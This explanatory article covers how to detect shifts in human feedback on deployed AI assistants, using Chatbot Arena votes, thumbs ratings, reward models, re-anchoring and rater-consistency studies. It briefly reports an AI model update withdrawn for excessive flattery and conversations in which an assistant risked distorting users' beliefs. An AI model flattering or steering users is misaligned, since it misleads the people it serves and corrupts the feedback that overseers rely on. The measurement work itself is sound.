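# Detecting shifts in human feedback on deployed AI systems

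## What is a human feedback signal, and what can make it shift?

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI record how people react to the answers. Some reactions are deliberate, such as when a user presses a thumbs-up button or a paid worker rates an answer four out of five. Others come from ordinary use, such as when someone rephrases a question. A feedback signal is any recorded reaction that developers use to judge or train a system, and a rater is any user or paid worker whose judgment is recorded.

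Feedback signals can shift over time, which the statistical literature calls drift. For example, approval of an assistant might stay at 81% all spring and then settle at 75% from June onwards. The assistant may have become worse, but people may also have started asking about other things, different people may be giving feedback, or the same people may have come to expect more. Detecting a shift means finding a change larger than chance would explain, and it is usually easier than identifying the cause.

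### Thumbs, votes, scores and things people do anyway

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is an absolute rating, because the user judges one answer on its own. Developers track the share of ratings that are thumbs-up and compare it between two versions of a model in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant from Meta's chatbot, where users can press and hold an answer to attach a heart. The team trained a model to predict hearts and applied it to the answers that ten versions of the chatbot gave to 10,000 fixed prompts. The average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that those versions produced in live tests, so the team recommends it as a release criterion, alongside separate checks on helpfulness and safety. However, ten versions is a small sample, and Meta had not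 yet trained any of them to attract hearts, which would be a harder test of the predictor. Favourable feedback can also mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model for excessive flattery, although users in early tests had seemed to like it.

A side-by-side vote is a relative judgment. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a public website where a visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The designers chose comparisons over scores because it is hard to get a crowd of strangers to grade by the same standard. The votes feed a leaderboard that AI companies cite widely. Voters can also choose "tie" or "both are bad", though "both are bad" is an absolute judgment.

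Judgments for training come largely from paid raters. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how a developer agrees on detailed written instructions with a data vendor, whose workers deliver judgments in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. A worker can score a single answer from 1 to 5, but more often compares two answers and marks which is better and by how much. Developers commonly reduce that comparison to a win or loss before training.

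Implicit signals are things users do without intending them as feedback, such as rephrasing a request, correcting the assistant, accepting or ignoring a code suggestion, leaving, or coming back the next day. Product teams use these signals to find failures and guess at satisfaction, and researchers have begun to train models on them. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used mouse trails and webcam estimates of gaze from 59 crowd workers to raise a preference model's accuracy from 55% to 64%.

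### How few people answer

Researchers use implicit signals because explicit ones are scarce. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 developers who used Google's internal coding assistant for nine weeks. In about 36,000 turns, the developers gave about 200 thumbs ratings (0.6%), which appeared in only 2% of conversations. Han and colleagues report that about one message in a thousand on Meta's chatbot gets a heart.

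The text of the conversation contains more feedback. A language model applied to the Google developers' follow-up prompts detected some sentiment, mostly irritation, in about 8% of turns. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), based on close annotation of 109 public conversations, reports a far higher share in long exchanges, where more than half of what users write at later turns contains some kind of feedback.

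How satisfied users appear depends heavily on which signal a developer reads. In a sample of ChatGPT messages examined in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), 86% of explicit feedback was thumbs-up. In the Google logs, about 7% of turns sounded negative and 1% positive. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar lean in 88,920 ChatGPT conversations, where automatic labels marked 12% as dissatisfied and 5% as satisfied. Yet by July 2025, OpenAI's own classifier, which also uses the user's next message, was labelling more than four times as many exchanges good as bad. Part of this disagreement probably comes from the classifiers. OpenAI's agreed only slightly with human labellers (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the labellers agreed little more with each other (0.20). The absolute level of an implicit signal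 therefore means little, but changes in it may be informative if the classifier stays the same.

### How votes become training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments to change a model. Developers have a language model write two or more answers to each of many prompts and ask raters which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, which is higher for answers that raters would probably prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Because the reward model replaces the raters at this stage, the standards they applied during data collection continue to shape the system long after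 collection ends.

Raters disagree with each other and with themselves, so a reward model needs a rule that links scores to probabilities. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Chiang and colleagues also use to rank whole chatbots. It gives each competitor a score $\xi$ and sets

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

Suppose answer A has a score of 1.2 and answer B has a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.45, and 1/(1 + 0.45) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that A will win 69 votes in 100. The training penalty for each vote is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. The penalty is 0.37 if the rater picks A and 1.17 if the rater picks B. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty small.

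Only the gap between the two scores matters, so A still wins 69 times in 100 if both scores rise by 1. If raters became harsher on all answers by the same amount, thumbs-up ratings would fall, but their choices between A and B could stay the same, and a Bradley–Terry ranking would not change. Lambert also points out that the preferred answer need not be correct, since raters only chose it over the alternative they were shown.

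### Five things that can change

Between a user's question and a number on a dashboard lie five steps. Call the prompt $x$, the answer $y$, the rater who responds $u$, the verdict that this person reaches $v$, and the recorded signal $z$. Counting only exchanges that somebody rated, the chance of seeing a given signal is

$$P(z) = \sum_{x,y,u,v} P(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,P(u \mid x,y)\,P(v \mid x,y,u)\,P(z \mid v)$$

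The sum averages, over all cases, the product of five factors: the prompts, the answers, who responds, the standard they apply, and how the interface records the response. Any of these can change on its own. Two can also change in opposite directions and cancel out, so a flat line on the dashboard does not prove that none of them changed.

Prompts change with the time of year and with users' habits. Questions about tax, for example, increase before the filing deadline. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of consumer ChatGPT use in June 2024 to 73% a year later, more because existing users changed what they did with the product than because new users joined.

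A model's answers can change when its developer updates it. For example, its recipes might start to leave out a step. Users may not know about the update, because the product keeps its name. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier tests in which ChatGPT's underlying model handled a number of tasks differently in June 2023 than it had in March.

Who responds is easy to overlook when so few do. An employer might first offer an assistant to volunteers and later to the whole staff, sceptics included. Even with a fixed set of users the willing few can change. Suppose 80% of users are content, and 1% of the content and 1% of the discontented press a thumb. Approval reads 80%. If the discontented become a little more inclined to complain and 1.5% of them now press, approval drops to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%, though nobody has changed their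 mind about anything. (A change like this also alters the first two factors, since it brings more of the failed exchanges into the rated pool.)

A rater's standard is the quality an answer must reach before they accept it. Using a better assistant for a month can raise that standard, so a rater who returns to the old one may give a thumbs-down to the kind of summary they used to like. Chen and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena votes became harsher for models that had not changed.

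Finally, a change to the interface can shift the signal. If an app moves its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons from below the answer into a menu, mainly users who feel strongly will look for them. Arena added its "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, five days after its public log began, and before that a voter who disliked both answers had no way to record it. Paid raters have the same problem with an eight-point preference scale, which has no midpoint, so a rater who sees no difference must still favor one answer. The line between interface and standard is somewhat blurry, though, because the display can affect the verdict itself as well as how it is recorded. Lambert notes that users can think a model is less intelligent when it replies too fast.

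### When the mix moves and nobody judges differently

A change in the mix of prompts or raters, called a composition change, can move an average even when no individual judgment changes. For example, suppose users approve of 90% of an assistant's answers on coding and 60% of its answers on personal advice. If those rates stay the same but a larger share of the prompts ask for personal advice, the overall approval rate falls.

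| Share of coding / personal advice | Calculation | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% | 81% |
| 50 / 50 | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% | 75% |

The fall of 6 points is the share of prompts that moved (20%) times the gap in approval between the topics (30 points). The model has not changed, and a coder or an advice-seeker is just as likely to approve as before. Even if the developer had meanwhile improved the model, so that approval rose to 92% on coding and 62% on advice, the overall figure would still have fallen, to 77%.

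Whether a move from code to conversation raises or lowers the average depends on the product and is hard to guess. In ChatGPT's logs, personal topics did better than technical ones. OpenAI's classifier found more than seven good exchanges for each bad one in self-expression, but only 2.7 in technical help. Such a move there would raise the average and could hide a real decline in the model. The classifier agreed only weakly with human labellers, so the exact ratios are not very reliable, but a developer who assumed the ordering in the table above would correct for the move in the wrong direction.

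### The shape of a shift, and where it comes from

An abrupt shift happens from one day to the next, and a release or a redesigned button is a likely cause. Gradual shifts build over weeks or months, which is how standards and user populations tend to change. Recurring shifts follow a schedule. For example, an assistant that students use for homework gets different prompts in term time than in August, so a developer who compares August with May will see a shift that is only seasonal. The timing of a shift narrows the list of possible causes but doesn't settle which one is responsible, since a release can coincide with the start of term.

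Shifts also differ in whether the deployed system caused them. An intrinsic shift would have happened without the system, for example because a rival's product raised users' expectations. A model-induced shift, also called performative drift or auto-induced distributional shift, is caused by the system. Strictly, this includes a drop in ratings after a bad update, but the more troublesome cases are those where the system has changed its users. An assistant that readily makes decisions for people may teach them to ask for decisions, so that their later prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings partly reflect its influence.

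Shifts in real feedback records are seldom easy to classify. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, sampled over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share in which the assistant risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions rose over that period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, near the release of two new models. Risky topics had become more common, but the share also rose within those topics, so the mix of subjects cannot be the whole explanation. The releases alone cannot explain the rise either, because it spread over several months instead of appearing as the expected step. More vulnerable people may have started to give feedback, or users may have grown comfortable confiding in Claude. Better models may also have produced fewer plain failures to complain about, leaving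 the other conversations as a larger part of the pool. The study could not separate these explanations, and users' growing comfort with Claude would count as a model-induced shift, while a change in who gives feedback might not.

Developers still have to act on these numbers, and the right action depends on what caused the change. In the earlier example, approval fell from 81% to 75%. If an update made the answers worse, the developer should roll it back. If the mix of prompts changed, a rollback won't help. The developer should instead reweight the ratings to the old 70/30 mix, which returns the figure to 81%, and might also work on personal advice, which is now half the traffic and has 60% approval. If users have come to expect more, reverting to last year's model is unlikely to help, because they would judge it by their new standard. If dissatisfied users have only become quicker to submit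 ratings, the model may need no action.

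## Did the raters change, or did the model?

In the first half of 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had gotten worse since its release in March. OpenAI denied degrading it. The programmer Willison (2023) thought it more likely that users were noticing more flaws because the novelty had worn off. Either explanation would account for the complaints, and thumbs ratings from ordinary use can't show which is right.

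Distinguishing a change in the raters from a change in the model requires holding one of them fixed. A tester can put the same questions to an old and a new version of the model to see whether it changed. Alternatively, people can keep rating a model that stays the same, which shows whether ratings change even when the model doesn't.

### ChatGPT did change in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in an opinion survey in March but 22.1% in June, when it otherwise tended to reply that it had no personal opinions. Its accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. To see how much of the change was random, the team ran each GPT-3.5 version twice on the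 survey. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, but differed between the two versions on 27%.

A model's answers can change without getting worse. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% in the June version, mainly because that version wrapped its code in formatting marks that a programming environment rejects. With those marks removed, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% in the earlier version to 70% in the June version.

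The prime-number result is also less clear than it looks. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the first version of the study, notes that the original test contained only primes. When the critics added 500 composites with no small factors, GPT-4 mostly guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so neither version could really tell primes from composites. The revised study used 500 primes and 500 composites and still found the drop to 51.1%, but it drew its composites at random. About four in five composites of that size divide by 2, 3 or 5, so the March version may have been good only at spotting these easy ones. Zou himself said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse overall.

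Whether GPT-4 had lost an ability or only changed how it usually responded makes little difference to someone whose program stopped working in June. A drop in ratings after such an update would reflect a real change in the product. Services still change this way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

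### Keeping a model frozen

A frozen reference is a model version, or a saved set of answers, that stays the same while people keep judging it. If their verdicts change, the model can't be the cause. The Arena study by Chen and colleagues (a different Chen from the one who tested ChatGPT) applies this idea to votes on Chatbot Arena. Arena left older models in circulation, though not in order to measure its voters, so people voted on the same pairs of models for months, seeing the names only after each vote.

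The team sorted the 129 models in Arena's public log by whether they could have changed. Thirty-three were dated snapshots, versions such as gpt-4-0613 that a company offers as fixed. Another 73 had fixed open weights, meaning the developer had published the model's parameters as a single file. The other 23 had names that a company can reassign to a newer model, so the team dropped every vote involving them. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

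The study uses a simple model of a verdict. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and let $r$ be the voter's standard. The voter presses "both are bad" when

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

and otherwise picks the better answer. Suppose the answers are worth 5 and 7 on some scale. A voter with a standard of 6 votes for the second. A voter with a standard of 8 rejects both, although the second answer is still better than the first by the same 2 points.

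For a fixed pair of models, "both are bad" votes can therefore become more common because voters' standards rise, or because voters read more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers the quality they perceive. The study counts both as voters becoming pickier, since the votes look the same either way. The remaining possibility is that the answers got worse for reasons unrelated to the voter, such as harder prompts or a change in how a company runs the model.

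### Why each pair needs its own baseline

The plain average of all votes would be misleading, because Arena kept adding better models. Suppose a pair of weak models gets "both are bad" in 25% of votes and a pair of strong models in 10%. At first, 80% of votes are on the weak pair, so the average is 22%. Five months later, voters are harsher and both figures have risen by 5 percentage points, but 80% of votes are now on the strong pair, so the average has fallen to 18%.

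Chen and colleagues avoid this by comparing each pair only with itself. Their regression is

$$\text{BothBad}_{i} = \alpha_{p} + \beta \cdot \text{months} + \text{error}$$

The left side is 1 if vote $i$ was "both are bad" and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_p$ gives each pair $p$ its own baseline, called a fixed effect, to account for how good the two models are. The slope $\beta$ then measures how much the share of "both are bad" votes rises per month for a given pair. In the example above, $\beta$ would be 1 point a month, although the plain average fell.

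### The same pairs, judged more harshly

On Arena, the slope was 1.71 percentage points a month, and the average share was 17.1%. The slope's standard error was 0.18 (95% interval roughly 1.4 to 2.1). That figure allows for events that affect every vote in a given week, such as a news story or a fault on the site. If the team had allowed only for similarities between votes on the same pair, the standard error would have been 0.07. The million votes all come from 68 weeks, so they hold less information than a million independent votes would.

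The rise is also visible without a regression. Fourteen model pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Some pairs matched small open models, but one was gpt-4-0613 against claude-2.0, among the strongest match-ups of 2023.

The direction of the trend is more certain than its speed. Most of the votes (92%) come from 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair that stayed in circulation for only about two months. No large group of pairs runs through the whole period, so the regression links many short, overlapping records. In the regression, a given pair was 17.8 percentage points more likely to get "both are bad" in August 2024 than in May 2023 (standard error 2.7). Among the few pairs that people judged for six months or more, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

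Across the whole site, improvement in the models almost completely hid the change in the raters. A model picked from the August 2024 votes has an expected score of about 78% against one picked from the May 2023 votes, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" was 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

### Harder prompts, altered models and redesigned pages

A rise in "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs could have causes other than voters becoming pickier, and the team tested the main alternatives. If one of these explained the whole rise, there should be no rise among votes it could not have affected. The table shows several groups of such votes. Its last column divides each group's monthly rise by its average share of "both are bad" votes, because groups with a low share have less room to change.

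| Votes included | Rise per month (points) | Average "both are bad" share | Rise relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 | 17.1% | 10% |
| Easy, one-question English prompts | 1.30 | 14.7% | 9% |
| Two dated OpenAI or Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 | 13.0% | 11% |
| Two open-weight models | 2.12 | 23.2% | 9% |
| Two models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 11.9% | 10% |
| Pairs judged for six months or more | 1.10 | 12.4% | 9% |

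People may have asked harder questions as they learned what chatbots could do. Arena's log includes labels for each prompt's language, whether it involves code or math, and seven marks of difficulty, such as complexity and the need for expert knowledge. Adjusting for all of these lowers the slope only from 1.71 to 1.63. The rise also appears in each of the seven most common languages.

These labels are crude, though. Together with prompt length and conversation length, they explain only about 2% of the variation in verdicts within pairs. Unrecorded features of the prompts could matter more. If a full description of every prompt could explain 10% of the variation, and the unrecorded features were as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones, the slope would fall to 0.98, which is still a clear rise but a much smaller one.

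The obvious remedy is to compare verdicts on identical prompts, but the log has no prompt text. It does mark prompts that recur very often, but the slope among those is 1.61 with a standard error of 0.96, which is too imprecise to help. A later release with text might allow a more precise estimate, because visitors often repeat prompts. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that 7.3% of the prompts their models received from Arena in December 2024 came back word for word in January. Until someone makes that comparison, the most serious rival explanation is probably that prompts gradually got harder in ways the labels miss.

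The supposedly frozen models may also have changed. A company can alter a model's hidden instructions or maximum answer length without changing its parameters. Such a change would often affect how much the model writes, so Chen and colleagues tracked the length of answers from 40 models. Only eight passed their test for stability. For example, answers from the open-weight model llama-3-70b-instruct grew by almost 6% a month, while those from gpt-4-0613 barely changed in over a year. Pairs of stable models still show a rise of 1.16 points a month, which is as large as the main result relative to their average.

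Stable length is only indirect evidence that a model is unchanged, and a dated name doesn't guarantee it. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), researchers used the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to judge other AI systems and ran the same experiment in May and June 2026. An effect that appeared in all eight May runs was exactly zero in all eight June runs, and they concluded that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. Their evidence doesn't include confirmation from OpenAI, and a software fault in the experiment could also produce exact zeros, although the team says it checked the procedure. Saved answers are therefore a safer reference than a hosted model, because nobody can update them.

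Changes to the voting page are easier to rule out. The public history of Arena's software lists 56 of them during the period, eleven of them large. The rise continues between changes, at 2.61 points a month when the data is split only at the large changes and 1.03 when it is split at all of them. At the large changes, the share moved up or down by 1.6 points on average, no more than at other dates the team picked for comparison. These are the dates on which programmers changed the code, and the site may have adopted the changes later. There was one real jump on 7 August 2024, in the last week of the log, when traffic rose by almost a third and the share of "both are bad" votes rose by nearly 9 points, perhaps because a different group of users had arrived. Without that week, the rise is 1.56 points a month.

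### Did the same people become pickier?

The rise could also reflect a change in who was rating, if Arena's early visitors were enthusiasts and its later ones sceptics. Researchers who study online product reviews usually explain falling ratings this way.

On Arena, the rise persists when each voter is compared only with themselves. Among 24,508 voters who appear in the log over at least a month, "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.90 points a month. A stricter comparison, limited to cases where the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, gives a rise of 2.30 points a month, with a standard error of 0.68, but uses only 11,642 votes.

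Newcomers were harsher too. Among voters' first recorded votes, the team found that "both are bad" became 1.25 points more likely with each passing month. Someone who first voted in August 2024 was about 12 points more likely to reject a given pair than someone who first voted in May 2023. These people had little or no history on Arena, so they probably brought the higher standard with them, although later arrivals may also have been a different kind of person.

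"Voter" here means a network address, which the log stores in scrambled form. Chiang and colleagues use addresses in the same way to look for suspicious voting. An office or university can put hundreds of people behind one address, so some of what looks like one person growing stricter may be a change in who was voting. A regular visitor who changes internet provider also looks like a newcomer. The two results are therefore less independent than they seem. The long-term voters are also only 6% of all voters on these pairs, and they chose to come back.

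The most natural explanation for a rising standard is that people had grown used to better AI. Psychologists call this adaptation. People judge things against a reference level set by their past experience, and that level shifts as they experience more. Arena chooses which models a visitor sees, so the team could check whether seeing a strong model in one vote made people harsher in the next. It didn't, and the same voter was slightly milder after seeing a strong model, so if adaptation explains the rising standard, it must have happened slowly.

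However, the log doesn't record what other AI systems people were using. The average strength of the models on Arena also rose almost linearly with time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well. An experiment that gives some people stronger AI than others and then has everyone rate the same saved answers could settle whether using stronger AI raises people's standards. Trials that follow users for weeks come closer to this design than Arena does. Arena's visitors also chose to spend time comparing chatbots, so their standards may have risen faster than most people's. The votes end in August 2024, before most of the systems people now use existed, so they cannot show whether standards kept rising at this pace or levelled off.

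### Why the ranking barely moved

Absolute verdicts became harsher, but choices between answers stayed much the same. From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The increase came out of votes in which one answer won, and the share of ties did not change. The stronger model won about two-thirds of the votes that had a winner, and this share showed no trend over the same months (0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points for the total change).

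When a rater compares two answers on the screen, only the gap between them matters, as in the Bradley–Terry model, so the standard $r$ drops out. A rater who scores a single answer has to compare it with a remembered idea of "good enough", and that idea can change.

The protection is not guaranteed, though, because a higher standard also changes which votes have a winner. Suppose 60 votes in 100 have a winner and the stronger model wins 40 of them, or 67%. Stricter voters now mark nine of those 60 as "both are bad" instead. If the stronger model would have won six of the nine, it keeps 34 of the remaining 51 and its share is still 67%. If the weaker model would have won all nine, the stronger model's share rises to 78%, although nobody's preference between the two has changed. The flat line in 2024 suggests that the votes that dropped out resembled the ones that stayed. It is also evidence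 against voters having simply become careless, since random clicking would pull the share towards 50%.

The result is weaker for 2023. The stronger model's share fell by up to 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, and then settled at 4 to 6 points below its starting level. The share also pools hundreds of pairs, so opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out.

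Comparisons measure only the difference between answers, so they can't show whether all the models have improved or declined together. A rise in raters' standards cancels out only if it affects both answers equally. If raters start to care more about accuracy and less about charm, a charming but unreliable model will lose ground in comparisons too.

Comparison results can also change for other reasons. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* identifies a feature of the site's redesign as a main contributor to changes in scores. The feature lets visitors ask a follow-up question after voting and passes the winning answer on to the next two models. Even a stable win rate doesn't guarantee a robust ranking when the top models are close. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes an analysis of 57,477 Arena votes in which removing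 two votes changed which model came first.

### Subtracting the shift

If a shift affects all models alike, a developer can measure it on some of them and subtract it from the others, which is called re-anchoring. Chen and colleagues tested this on eighteen frozen models that each had at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. Seventeen showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, and the average rise across all eighteen was 1.40 points a month. Someone who tracked these models one at a time would have concluded that almost all of them were getting worse.

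For each model, the team set aside every pair that included it. From the remaining pairs, they estimated how much harsher verdicts were in each calendar month than at the start, and they subtracted that amount from the verdicts on the model's pairs. Suppose a model's share of "both are bad" votes rises from 15% in January to 22% in May, while verdicts on the other pairs become 6 points harsher. The adjusted figure for May is 16%, so only 1 point of the 7-point rise is specific to this model.

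This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall. The correction for each model came only from pairs that didn't include that model, so the reduction can't be circular. It means that most of the shift was common to all the models.

A company could do the same with a live product by sending a small random share of its traffic to an old version that it never alters. Suppose approval of the current assistant drops from 81% to 75%, as in the earlier example, and approval of the old version drops from 78% to 73% over the same weeks. The part that is specific to the current assistant is

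$$(75 - 81) - (73 - 78) = -6 + 5 = -1$$

so 5 of the 6 points have nothing to do with recent updates, and a rollback would recover about 1 point at best. The random assignment matters here, because otherwise the old version might receive different users or different questions.

Re-anchoring removes any effect the models share, such as a higher standard, harder prompts or a redesigned button. It can therefore show that an update didn't cause the drop in ratings without showing what did. To narrow down the cause, the study recommends a stricter reference, in which people keep rating the same saved answers to the same prompts, so that neither the model nor the task can change. It also suggests always asking raters separately which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable.

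Subtraction also assumes that every model moves by the same number of points. In the table above, pairs that started with more rejections also gained more, so this assumption seems only roughly true. A correction estimated on weak models could be too large for a strong one. References should therefore be about as good as the product. A developer will have to replace them as the product improves, preferably with a period in which people judge both the old and the new reference.

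The unadjusted figure is sometimes more useful than the adjusted one. If people's needs have grown, the unadjusted drop in approval accurately reflects how satisfied they are. Chen and colleagues advise platforms to report both figures.

### When old comparisons go stale

Reference models are useful only while people keep judging them, and Arena stops showing most of its models. Singh and colleagues examined 243 public models and found that Arena had cut 205 of them to almost no votes, although its code officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's old wins and losses still influence the ranking. The mix of prompt languages has also changed. English fell from over 80% of Arena prompts early on to nearly 50% by January 2025, while Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

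The Bradley–Terry model behind the ranking assumes that all comparisons come from the same kind of contest. If Tom beats Susan at chess and Susan beats Ronald at chess and tennis, Tom would probably beat Ronald at chess, but we can't predict who would win at tennis. Singh and colleagues simulated this problem with four models and two kinds of task. Model B, for example, beat model D 90% of the time on the first task and 20% of the time on the second. The first 1,000 contests were mostly on the first task and the next 1,000 mostly on the second. When all four models took part throughout, the ranking reflected their results on both tasks. When D dropped out halfway, it was ranked too low because it missed most of the contests on the task it did better on. The paper concludes that after a model's retirement "historical pairwise comparisons cease to represent present-day performance".

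The simulated reversal complicates the finding that relative verdicts are stable, but doesn't contradict it. The team chose the simulation's win rates to show that a reversal can happen, and did not measure how often it happens on Arena. For pairs that were still meeting in 2024, the stronger model's share stayed flat on average even as the prompts changed. But a developer can't assume that a model that left in 2023 would have the same rank today. For the same reason, a frozen reference has to keep receiving current prompts if it is to correct current ratings.

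Some of the team worked at Cohere, a company that competes on Arena and had complained that the site showed its models too rarely. The team's other main charge is that large companies test many private versions on Arena and publish only the best score. They counted 27 such versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates a model's quality, so a company's new entry can appear better than its old one by luck. Arena replied that the advantage is only about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

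Developers can also train on Arena data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate against a rival model on a set of Arena prompts, as judged by another AI model, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, went from 66.5% to 65.9%. So a model can gain on the leaderboard even if raters keep the same standards and the model gets better at little else.

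## Has a rater changed, or are the ratings noisy, careless or fake?

Votes on frozen models can show that raters as a group have become harsher, but not what happened to any one of them. A rater who used to accept a summary and now rejects it may have a stricter standard, may find the summary borderline and answer differently each time, or may have stopped reading before clicking. On a public site, some votes may come from people trying to promote a particular model. A developer who mistakes a changed rater for a careless one throws away evidence of a real shift. Keeping careless ratings can also make it look as if standards changed when they didn't.

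### Asking the same person twice

The simplest check is to show someone the same item again. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The task resembles a side-by-side vote on two AI answers. Each patient's description listed eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependents. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six cases appeared twice in every session, reshuffled to make them harder to recognize. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart.

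For each repeated case, the team calculated the share of a person's answers that matched their most common one, which they call response stability. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten has a response stability of 80%. Depending on the case, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual one. People were most consistent when nearly every feature favored the same patient.

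A rater with a 20% departure rate is less consistent than that figure may suggest. If each answer departs independently with that probability, two answers from the same person to the same case will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. Response stability can't fall below 50%, because the more frequent answer counts as the usual one. For the same reason, someone who answered a case ten times by tossing a coin would average about 62%. A stability of 80% is therefore about halfway between coin-tossing and perfect consistency.

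Most of these reversals don't look like carelessness. In a smaller earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people similar kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The 52 people in the larger of its two experiments were over 99% stable on the easy cases and 86–88% stable on the controversial ones. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice (on one case, an average of 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1). A careless rater would more likely answer quickly and get easy cases wrong too. The later study by Keswani and colleagues also found more reversals on cases that were close calls by the person's own priorities. However, its least consistent group answered faster than another group that also reversed often, so some people in the least consistent group may have been careless.

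### Comparing reversals within and between sessions

Sessions in the 2025 study took about 22 minutes. Few people change their moral views in that time, so if someone answers the same case differently twice in one session, the cause is almost certainly noise. Reversals between sessions include the same noise plus any real change. Let $w$ be the share of repeated cases that people answer differently within a session, $b$ the share they answer differently between sessions, and $c$ the share on which their view has really reversed. Then

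$$b = (1-c)\,w + c\,(1-w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{b-w}{1-2w}$$

If a rater's view hasn't changed, the two answers differ as often as they would within a session, but if it has reversed, they differ unless noise hides the reversal.

Suppose raters contradict themselves on 15% of repeated cases within a session and on 22% between sessions a month apart. Then $c$ is 0.07/0.70, so they have really changed their minds on 10% of the cases. If both figures were 15%, the raters would be just as inconsistent on any given day, but there would be no evidence of change. (These numbers are invented. Keswani and colleagues pooled both kinds of repeat in the results they published, although their design would allow the comparison.)

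The comparison needs a lot of data, so a developer would usually have to pool ratings from many raters. With 100 repeated cases of each kind, the gap of 7 points is only slightly larger than its standard error, and with 1,000 it is four times the standard error. The calculation also goes wrong if people remember a case from ten minutes earlier and repeat their answer, because $w$ is then too low and $c$ too high.

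A bad mood that lasts a whole session would also count as a change of view. A third session helps, since a rater who goes from A to B and back to A has probably not changed their standard. Sustained stress is harder to deal with, because raters who review distressing material for weeks might judge differently for as long as the work lasts. Since they share the same conditions, they might also all shift in the same direction, and averaging their ratings wouldn't remove the effect. In 2026, researchers proposed a way to audit preference data for this effect, but they have only published a plan, so the effect remains a hypothesis.

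### How much can 60 answers show?

Six repeated cases could easily miss a change in how someone decides. For example, a person might start giving more weight to dependents, which would affect many cases but perhaps none of those six. Keswani and colleagues therefore also used all 60 answers from each session to estimate how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then used the estimates from two sessions to predict the person's choices in 10,000 random comparisons and measured how often the predictions agreed:

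$$\text{model stability} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If the predictions agree on 85% of comparisons and chance alone would give 50%, model stability is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70.

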